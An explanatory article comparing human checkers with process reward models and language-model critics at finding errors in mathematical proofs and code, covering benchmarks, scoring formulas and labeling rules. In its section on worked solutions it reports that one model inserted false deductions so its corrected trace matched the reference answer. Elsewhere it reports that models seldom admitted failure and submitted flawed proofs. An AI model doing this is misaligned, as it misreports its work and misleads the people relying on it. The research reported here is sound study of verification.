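# Humans and automated verifiers compared at locating errors in mathematical and coding solutions

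## Reasoning traces, human checkers and automated verifiers

A large language model that solves a mathematical problem or writes a program usually sets out its work in steps. The solution, proof or code it writes is a *trace*, and the person or automated system that judges it is a *checker*. *Detection* means correctly saying whether a trace contains any error. *Localization* means naming the step or passage where the error is, usually the first wrong step. A checker that reports an error where there is none raises a *false alarm*.

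Both people and software can do this work. Automated checkers built on language models are called *verifiers*, and there are two main types. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score the correctness of each step in a trace. A *language-model critic* writes out which parts of the trace are wrong and why. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to supply rewards when training new models.

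A short example shows why anyone would check the steps at all. Suppose a model has to find the larger solution of x² + 6 = 5x and writes:

1. Subtract 5x from both sides: x² − 5x + 6 = 0.
2. Factor the left side: (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0.
3. So x = 2 or x = 3.
4. The larger solution is 3.

The final answer is correct, but steps 2 and 3 are both wrong. The factors in step 2, (x + 2)(x + 3), multiply out to x² + 5x + 6. They would give the solutions −2 and −3, so step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, and the two errors cancel. A final-answer check passes the trace because it only compares the last line with a stored answer, and both are 3.

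Solutions to hard problems often reach the correct final answer through a wrong step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts look for the first wrong step in 1,700 solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found one in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems (the GSM8K set) and in 51.8% of those to the hardest set, Omni-MATH. Those solutions came from open models of 2024 or earlier, but stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found that also requiring a correct proof cut the final-answer accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Many problems that ask for a proof have no final answer to compare.

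### Who the human checkers are

The human checkers in this research differ widely from study to study. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 participants each checked ten solutions to grade-school word problems. They had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Those who read plain text succeeded 73.5% of the time and took about 65 seconds per problem. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine people who knew reasoning models well and who looked for the faulty steps in an example trace. The survey was meant to find out what tools such users want, so it gives no accuracy figure to compare with a verifier's.

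In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed model-written Python. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the language, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each review. Some still lacked knowledge a task needed, such as familiarity with a particular library. McAleese and colleagues write that one could surely find people who outperform their models, and claim only that these reviewers are typical of the contractors OpenAI employs.

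Other studies used checkers with strong mathematical backgrounds. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited thirteen judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 52 annotators, 35 of whom held at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The first grading of an olympiad-level response took them 90 minutes on average. Zheng and colleagues required checkers to have doctoral-level expertise and pass an examination.

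Averaging these groups into one human score would be misleading, because they differed in role as well as skill. Researchers were mostly measuring the code reviewers and the people who checked word problems, whereas the judges and graduate annotators mostly supplied the *reference labels*, the judgments that researchers treat as true when they score a checker. The judges and graduate annotators also had help. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions after finding that even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach. The Hard2Verify annotators could consult language models. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The model's agreement with the judges did not change significantly afterward, which is some reassurance that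 the lists had not swayed the verdicts.

### How a process reward model reaches a verdict

A PRM is trained on labeled steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the best-known set, PRM800K, for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the collection they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution. To be hired, labelers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of thirty test questions.

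During training the model sees the problem and the trace up to the end of some step, and learns to predict that step's label. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, set out the mathematics. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the probabilities that the PRM gives to each step being correct, the probability that the first error falls at step j is

P(j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ).

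Training raises P(j) at the labeled position. If a PRM gave the four steps of the quadratic example scores of 0.98, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.25 (invented numbers), its probability that the first error is at step 2 would be 0.98 × (1 − 0.12), or about 86%.

To turn those scores into a verdict, researchers choose a threshold and flag the first step that scores below it. If no step does, the trace passes. In the example, a threshold of 0.5, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses, flags step 2. A threshold of 0.1 flags nothing, and 0.99 flags step 1, even though that step is correct. A PRM's error rate therefore depends partly on the threshold. For PRMs that give numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on the grade-school problems and kept it for the olympiad problems, and Pandit and colleagues followed their procedure. Neither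 choice is unreasonable, but a PRM that does badly on hard proofs may do so partly because its threshold was set on easy arithmetic.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them. They usually have a language model finish a partial solution many times, then label the latest step by how often the finished versions reach the correct answer. Such a label measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. This method would probably mislabel the bad factoring in the quadratic example, since a model that continues from it may well arrive at 3. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection and add that the labels depend on which model finishes the solutions. In their tests, a PRM they trained on PRM800K's human labels held up much better on hard problems than PRMs trained on estimated labels.

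Estimated labels can be checked by hand, at least in small numbers. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a PRM for the reasoning behind software tests, and manual inspection led to corrections in 46 of 450 step labels. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids estimating labels by training on synthetic chains of logical steps whose validity is known from how they were made. Gadetsky and colleagues use no labels and instead train on the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to a plus sign (for correct) and a minus sign (for incorrect) after each step.

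### How a critic works

A critic can be an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. It reads the problem and the entire trace, usually reasons at length, and then gives a verdict. One trace from Zheng and colleagues relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critic QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model, tested the identity at 30°, got two values of opposite sign, and identified the step containing the error. A PRM would have given that step a low score without an explanation. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call PRMs discriminative verifiers and critics generative verifiers.

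Pandit and colleagues found that a verifier labelled steps more accurately when it reasoned more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61 out of 100 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest, on a measure that balances errors caught against correct steps passed. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B at its low setting barely helped. The wording of the prompt also affected results. Gemini 2.5 Pro located first errors considerably better when asked for a yes or no on every step, with the first "no" taken as its answer, than when asked directly for the first wrong step. Some weaker models did worse with the step-by-step prompt.

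Developers can also train a model to find errors. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques of code and used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family. As in a code review, its critiques quote a passage and comment on what is wrong with it. In one case, a function was supposed to open only files inside a certain directory, which it checked by comparing the beginning of the file path. CriticGPT quoted the comparison and pointed out that a similarly named directory would pass the check. Such critics also report bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a spurious one.

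Proof assistants and test suites are a third kind of checker. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, accepts or rejects each line. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned verifier, which predicts a verdict, from a programmatic check, which the computer executes. Programmatic checks require the trace to be in a form the computer can process. Most mathematical traces are in ordinary language, and translating them can introduce errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a sound step that used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. Lean rejected the translated step because it named the theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept, and the labelling procedure recorded a misapplied theorem. A failed test proves that a program is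 faulty but does not locate the faulty line, and passing tests show only that the program works on the inputs tested.

### Three designs of comparison

The cleanest way to compare human and automated checkers is to use *planted errors*, which are inserted on purpose so that their locations are known in advance. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. Other contractors and critic models then reviewed the code. Because the people who inserted the bugs supply the ground truth, the design can support a claim that one checker finds more bugs than another in the same code.

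The result may not carry over to the errors that models make unaided. McAleese and colleagues say that inserted bugs are quite different from natural ones, and on average more severe and harder for people to catch. They also asked contractors to favour bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which probably made the test harder for critics than a random set of bugs would have. To count false alarms fully, researchers also need traces with no errors. Zhou and colleagues, who also used planted errors, included 50 correct solutions in their pool of 500.

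A second design scores verifiers against human labels on naturally occurring errors, using the agreement between two people as the baseline. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs. The judges agreed on whether a proof was correct 90.4% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-5 could replace a second judge on proofs like these. It cannot show that GPT-5 is better than the judges, because every disagreement counts against GPT-5, even when the judge overlooked something. Humans and verifiers also did not always have the same information in such studies. In Hard2Verify, the annotators had the official solutions, while the verifiers' prompt contained only the problem and the trace.

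The third design is a blind rating. Contractors for McAleese and colleagues saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it missed a serious problem and whether it contained invented bugs. Only this design measures whether a comment is useful to its reader. Its weakness is that raters may reward length or style and may be unable to test an obscure claim. To reduce that risk, McAleese and colleagues showed raters a description of a known bug, and the raters then agreed with one another more often.

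The raters preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. A person had already spotted each of these errors during ChatGPT's training, so the comparison excluded bugs that every human reviewer had missed.

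## What counts as locating an error

Judging a written critique takes a person's time, so most researchers who compare checkers on mathematics set tasks that a computer can score. A checker may have to answer up to three questions: whether the trace contains an error, which step is the first wrong one, and what is wrong with that step. Many checkers are good at telling whether there is an error but bad at finding the first wrong step.

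In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) scored models on whether they flagged a flawed solution, named the wrong step and gave the right reason. The test used 2,999 solutions to questions built from grade-school problems, 1,571 of them flawed. The strongest model tested, GPT-4-Turbo, flagged 91.8% of the flawed solutions but identified the right step in only 48.8%, so it blamed the wrong step in nearly half of those it caught. It gave both the right step and the right reason in 46.3%, so it could almost always explain an error it had located. A high detection rate can also come from flagging nearly everything. The small model Phi-3-Mini flagged 98.5% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 11.3% of the correct ones.

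Newer models show the same gap. Pandit and colleagues report that on the proofs in Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 90 out of 100 at telling sound proofs from flawed ones and 70 at identifying the first error. The pattern is similar outside mathematics. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, the best model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly and located the first error in 65.8% of traces. *AgentProcessBench* suggests, as a hypothesis, that one early mistake makes many later steps wrong, and that those later errors are easier to notice than the first one.

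### The ProcessBench task and its score

Zheng and colleagues gave the first-error task its most widely used form. A checker receives a problem and a trace whose steps are numbered from 0, and must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. An answer that misses the label by even one step gets no credit.

Their definition of a wrong step covers calculation or algebra mistakes, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. They told annotators to use their own expertise for errors not on that list.

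The trace with the false cosine identity, described earlier, shows the reason for scoring only the first error. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the problem is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Step 2 uses the false identity to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). Step 3 then uses the true equation cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which leads to the answer 28 when the correct answer is 152. Step 2 is plainly wrong, but people can reasonably disagree about whether step 3 is correct.

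The score combines two rates. Let a be the share of flawed traces in which the checker names the labeled first step, and b the share of correct traces that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains that, for a PRM, a flawed trace counts toward *a* only if the first step scored below the threshold is the labeled one. A PRM that gives the wrong step a very low score gets no credit if it has already flagged a sound step. The name F1 can mislead because in machine learning it usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of errors found). Pandit and colleagues call the ProcessBench version "balanced F1" and report it next to balanced accuracy, the average of *a* and *b*.

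Suppose a checker reads 100 traces, 60 of them flawed. It flags 48 of the flawed traces, names the faulty step in 36 of those, and passes 34 of the 40 correct ones. The table compares it with a checker that passes everything.

| Measure | Example checker | Checker that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces flagged (detection) | 48 of 60 = 80% | 0% |
| Right first step named (localization, a) | 36 of 60 = 60% | 0% |
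| Correct traces passed (b) | 34 of 40 = 85% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy, (a + b) / 2 | 72.5% | 50% |
| F1, 2ab / (a + b) | about 70% | 0% |

The example checker's F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.85 / 1.45, or about 70%. The 12 flawed traces it flagged at the wrong step lower this score exactly as much as the 12 it missed. If the formula used the detection rate instead of the localization rate, the checker would score 82%.

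Some real models come close to the right-hand column. On the part of ProcessBench drawn from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct located 2.1% of the errors and passed 99.1% of the correct traces. Its balanced accuracy is 50.6%, which looks like chance, and its F1 is 4.1%. A checker that flags every trace isn't guaranteed 50% balanced accuracy, because it passes no correct traces and still has to name the right step in the flawed ones. Balanced accuracy therefore favors checkers that rarely flag errors, which is a good reason to prefer F1 for localization.

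Verifiers with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in how many errors they locate and how many false alarms they raise. On the same olympiad problems, QwQ-32B-Preview located 61.4% of the errors and raised false alarms on 45.4% of the correct traces, for an F1 of 57.8. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located only 38.7% of the errors but raised false alarms on 7.4% of the correct traces, for an F1 of 54.6. Someone who has to follow up every alarm would probably prefer Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, despite its lower F1.

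Neither measure depends on how common errors are, so neither shows what share of alarms will be genuine in practice. In the example above, 48 of the checker's 54 alarms are genuine, or 89%. If the same checker were given 1,000 traces of which only 100 are flawed, it would flag about 80 of those and raise false alarms on 135 (15%) of the other 900. Only 37% of its alarms would then be genuine.

### One proof under different labeling rules

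All of these scores take the reference label as given, and the label depends on what the labelers count as a wrong step. Consider this invented proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. This product is divisible by 3.
3. The numbers n − 1 and n + 1 are both even.
4. So the product is divisible by 4.
5. In fact step 3 holds only when n is odd. But one of n − 1 and n is always even, so the product is always even.
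6. A number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6, so n³ − n is divisible by 6.

Step 2 is true because one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, but the proof doesn't justify it. Step 3 is false when n is even. Step 4 follows from step 3 but is false for n = 2, where the product is 6. Step 5 corrects the mistake. Here is how four rules would label the proof.

| Step | Missing reasons count as errors | Only the first mistake gets a label | Nothing after a mistake is correct | Corrections count |
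|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | first error | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 | – | first error | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | – | – | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | – | – | wrong | correct |
| 6 | – | – | wrong | correct |

**A true but unjustified step.** Under Zheng and colleagues' definition, step 2 probably doesn't count as an error, since one sentence would fill the gap. In a harder proof, the missing reason might be most of the problem, and annotators would have to decide whether its absence affects validity. *LeanPRM* labels the first unjustified step as the error, and suggests, without testing it, that this convention explains most of its verifier's gap on ProcessBench. On the proof above, a verifier trained that way would answer 2 and be marked wrong against a label of 3.

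**A valid step from a false premise.** *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of single steps after an error as ill-defined, so it labels the whole text up to each point. Every label after the first error is therefore "wrong", which gives the "nothing after a mistake is correct" column. Pandit and colleagues also mark any step derived from a mistake as wrong. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, put such steps in a separate category. They call step 3 a native error and step 4 an *accumulation error*, meaning a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a wrong one. The choice matters most when researchers score every step, because one early mistake in a long trace can then cause a dozen steps to be marked wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues limit this effect by averaging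 within each trace before averaging across traces.

**A mistake corrected later.** Reasoning models often backtrack in this way. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, label a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes a PRM that works on a similar principle. For each step it estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid argument and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If αₜ and βₜ are those probabilities at step t, and pₜ is the probability that the argument is valid after step t, then

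pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ.

In the example, p should fall at step 3 and recover at step 5. A checker that reports no unresolved error at the end is right under this rule but wrong under ProcessBench's, so the rules can differ on whether a solution contains an error as well as on where the error is.

Yang and colleagues tested existing PRMs on solutions with correct final answers, comparing those with no wrong step to those in which the model had made an error and fixed it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the error-free solutions correctly but only 88% of the corrected ones. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59% and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that label everything after the first error as wrong or omit it. Whether these lower figures are failures depends on the use. If the reader needs to know only whether the finished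 argument holds, flagging a corrected mistake is a false alarm.

Labels estimated from final answers, by contrast, can mark a flawed step as correct, because a model that later fixes the flaw still reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model revise such labels, with instructions to mark a step "incorrect" whenever later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it.

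A solution can follow a flawed strategy without containing a false line. Suppose someone trying to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 factors it, expands the product back to n³ − n, and stops. Every line is true, so there is no wrong step to name, but nothing shows divisibility by 6. Lightman and colleagues labeled a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify but made no progress. In the first phase of their labeling, solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Such solutions don't fit the first-error task, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the few (under 1%) in which the final answer was wrong but annotators found no wrong step.

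Misreading the question causes a related problem, since the writer may go wrong at the start but write nothing obviously false until much later. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that language models tended to place these errors well after the labeled step, but showed no such tendency with calculation errors.

**A bug spread over several lines.** Suppose line 2 of a Python function sets `last = len(items)` and line 5 reads `items[last]`. Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so line 5 reads past the end of the list and the program crashes. Subtracting 1 on either line fixes it. One annotator might label line 2, which sets the unsuitable value, and another might label line 5, where the program crashes. A checker that correctly identifies the bug could therefore still choose a different line from the label. Zeng and colleagues, whose set includes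 222 solutions written as code, had annotators choose a single first wrong step for each flawed solution. In their code study, McAleese and colleagues worked from written descriptions of the bugs, so a critique did not have to match a line number.

### How the division into steps changes the score

Even when everyone agrees on the mistake, the score depends on how the solution is divided into steps. A checker that objected only to divisibility by 4 gets no credit when steps 3 and 4 of the proof are separate, but it would have located the error if they were one step.

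A random guess is also less likely to be right when a solution has more steps. Srivatsa and colleagues found that a randomly chosen step was the first wrong one 18.3% of the time in students' solutions to grade-school problems, which averaged 5.9 steps, and 9.5% of the time in solutions from PRM800K, which averaged 13.3. ProcessBench's flawed traces average 5.3 steps for grade-school problems and 8.9 for problems from OlympiadBench. Length may therefore explain part of the drop in scores from the grade-school problems to OlympiadBench, although the harder mathematics surely matters more.

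The number of steps also affects scores on correct traces. If a PRM falsely flags each sound step with probability 2%, independently, it passes 0.98⁵, or 90%, of correct five-step traces, but only 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of correct twenty-step traces. Cutting the same solution into smaller pieces could thus lower b, unless the smaller pieces are easier to judge. Raw per-step accuracy can rise instead, because splitting one long sound paragraph into five adds four steps that most checkers will pass, even though they find no more errors.

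Zheng and colleagues dealt with uneven steps by removing all line breaks from the solutions and having a language model insert new ones between complete units of reasoning. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they removed any whose final answer had changed. This makes steps more uniform within ProcessBench, but it doesn't make them match the steps in other datasets. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the field has no principled way to decide where a logical thought begins and ends. Most developers split at line breaks, so a process reward model may penalize a valid but incomplete thought because of where the break fell.

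A checker can work with different units from those researchers use to score it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules, verifies each one, and then maps the results back onto the original steps. This mapping affects the score, because a correct objection to a module must also be matched to the right step.

### What helps a model find the step

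Showing a model less of the trace can help it locate errors. In the proof above, step 6 depends only on steps 1, 2 and 5, so a checker doesn't need steps 3 and 4 to judge it. Mukherjee and colleagues built a method on this idea. A language model first lists each step's *premises*, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks the step by itself for mathematical mistakes and against its premises for logical ones. Finally, an algorithm follows the links between steps and marks an accumulation error wherever a sound step has a wrong premise.

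They compared this with giving the model the full trace up to the step in question. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o's average accuracy at classifying steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. Results for the open model Llama 3.1 70B on naturally flawed grade-school traces show where the gain came from:

| Type of step | Full trace | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% |
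| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% |

The largest gain is on accumulation errors, but the algorithm assigns that category by definition, and the gain would not count in a task that asks only for the first error. The 14-point gain on native errors is better evidence about localization. GPT-4o gained less on native errors, rising from 48.2% to 55.1%. The method also made models more likely to mark sound steps as wrong. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct traces fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, and its overall accuracy also fell.

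The reference labels in this study came from another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 items by hand and found problems with the error labels in 5. The models did much better on planted errors than on natural ones. When given the full trace, GPT-4o scored 75.3% on grade-school traces with planted errors and 53.8% on those with natural errors.

Another aid is a worked solution to compare against. Srivatsa and colleagues gave six models flawed traces and asked them to find the first wrong step under three conditions: with no help, with the reference solution, and with a corrected version of the trace. Each model produced the corrected version itself, rewriting the flawed trace with the reference while keeping the original approach and changing only what was necessary. The table gives the share of first errors that three of the models located.

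| Model and set | No help | Reference solution | Corrected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade-school | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, PRM800K | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, grade-school | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, PRM800K | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, grade-school | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, PRM800K | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

A reference solution often solves the problem differently from the flawed trace. In one example the flawed trace had six steps and the reference had three, and no intermediate value matched until the fourth step of the flawed trace. Comparing the flawed trace with a corrected version of it avoids this difficulty, provided the model can write one. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, often left the original mistake in place and added false deductions so that the last line matched the reference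 answer. It could solve the same step correctly when given only that step.

Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when a model would locate an error. The most informative feature, with 17.9% of the total importance, was how closely the worked solution matched the trace up to the error. Whether the model could solve the problem accounted for only 1.1%. Both this study and Mukherjee and colleagues' used models from 2024, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models. Srivatsa and colleagues used only traces with errors, so their results can't show whether a worked solution also reduces false alarms.

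## Comparisons on mathematical solutions

Until recently, language models mostly did poorly when tested as checkers of mathematics. In the 2023 MR-GSM8K tests described earlier, the strongest model correctly identified the faulty step in fewer than half of the flawed grade-school solutions. Even in 2025, an evaluation on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) found that models graded proofs badly. Several of the same researchers then got a much better result with newer models, far more problems and the simpler question of whether a proof is correct.

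Results since then depend heavily on the checker's task. When the task was only to accept or reject a competition proof, the best models of 2025 agreed with a human judge about as often as a second human judge did. They were much weaker at finding the first error. Models, including some from 2026, were also worse than people at deciding how many points a flawed proof deserves.

### Deciding whether a proof is correct

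Dekoninck and colleagues built the Open Proof Corpus from 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level and the rest come from undergraduate contests. Thirteen judges saw each problem, the official solution if there was one, and a proof without the name of the model that wrote it. They marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. Written guidelines set out how many omissions and small slips a correct proof could contain. Judges could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for under 3% of the proofs.

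They passed 43% of the proofs overall. The models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and 109 of those admissions came from o3.

The judges, former olympiad contestants who often had an official solution at hand, agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. If judges err independently, this implies that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that some came from unclear instructions, but most arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

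To test models as judges, the researchers set aside 292 proofs, 36% of them correct, and asked each model for a verdict on each proof. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the human label, both for a single pass and for the majority verdict of five passes.

| Judge | One pass | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
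| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

A checker that rejected all 292 proofs would be right 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored below that baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored only a few points above it in a single pass.

Dekoninck and colleagues put the judges' 90.4% at the top of this table, but that figure comes from the double-graded proofs across the whole corpus, not from the 292 that the models judged. They argue that this hardly matters because they drew the test proofs uniformly from the corpus. However, they drew them from its largest part, which leaves out several special collections, and 36% of the test proofs are correct, against 43% overall, so the two sets are similar but not the same. Sampling error on 292 proofs is also about three percentage points in either direction,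 so the data can't distinguish GPT-5's 89.3% or 90.8% from the human 90.4%, though they do distinguish all three from o3's score.

This is also only a test of detection. A model that rejects a flawed proof because it objects to a sound step gets full credit, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the model and the judge found the same flaw.

The researchers made OPC-R1-8B by training R1-Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on the judges' labels. The training raised the model's majority-vote accuracy by 17 points, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training proofs came from the same mix as the test proofs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with these competitions or with what these judges accept. The gain was smaller on proofs from other sources.

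Adding the official solution to the prompt made little difference to the accuracy of the models' verdicts. Accuracy changed by −0.3 points for GPT-5, −2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +2.8 for o3, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Srivatsa and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reference solution usually helped models locate the first error. The two results are compatible if a model can often tell that a proof is wrong without knowing a correct one, but needs more help to locate the error. The results could also differ because one set of models was stronger.

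Of the four models tested on each other's proofs, all but the open model Qwen3-235B judged their own least accurately. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 84.8% to 87.8% of those by each of the other three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 79.4% of its own and 91.6% of o3's. Anyone who uses a model to check proofs would therefore do better to use one that didn't write them.

Comparing two proofs also seems to be easier for a model than judging one. In one experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then chose one. A typical single attempt was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini labeled each proof as correct or incorrect, or scored it from 0 to 7, the chosen proof was correct about 36% of the time. When it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, the chosen proof was correct 47% of the time. Pairwise comparison requires several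 attempts, and the best of eight may still be wrong.

### Finding the first error in an olympiad proof

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test whether verifiers can find errors made by strong models on hard problems. They took 80 problems from ten olympiad-level competitions, focusing on contests from 2024 onward, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution per problem. After discarding unsuitable responses, such as those with a few very long steps, they had 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps. Annotators marked 780 of the steps wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

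The labeling rule counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or on a claim that the solution hasn't properly justified. The second step of the divisibility proof discussed earlier is a true statement given without a reason. If an annotator judged that gap serious enough, they would mark the step as the first error.

The researchers tested 23 critics and 6 PRMs, 29 verifiers in total. GPT-5 came first on almost every measure. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% at labeling single steps and 70.6% at finding the first wrong step. The table gives balanced F1, the harmonic mean introduced earlier, for some verifiers. In the whole-solution column, a verifier passes a solution only if it passes every step.

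| Verifier | Type | Single steps | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | critic | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | critic | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | critic | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | critic | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | critic | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | critic | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
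| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | PRM | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |

The best critics, including the open model gpt-oss-120B, beat every PRM by a wide margin. They were also newer and reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison can't separate the effect of writing a critique instead of scoring steps from the effect of being a stronger reasoner. Among models of similar size and age, training on step labels helped. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same generation as the large Qwen PRM, scored 16.4 at finding the first error, against 37.3 for the PRM. At 7 billion parameters, the chat model scored 16.0 and the PRM 32.5. A PRM built on a current reasoning model might do much better than the six tested.

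The large Qwen PRM had the best published F1 among PRMs on ProcessBench, 78.3, but scored only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B, a critic, fell further, from 58.0 to 2.5. The two tests differ in several ways. Hard2Verify's problems are harder, most have no short final answer, its solutions were written by stronger models and so probably contain subtler mistakes, and its labeling rule is stricter about poor justification. Any of these could explain a large part of the drop. Pandit and colleagues' data suggest that the writer matters. When they had three models check each other's work, the models caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

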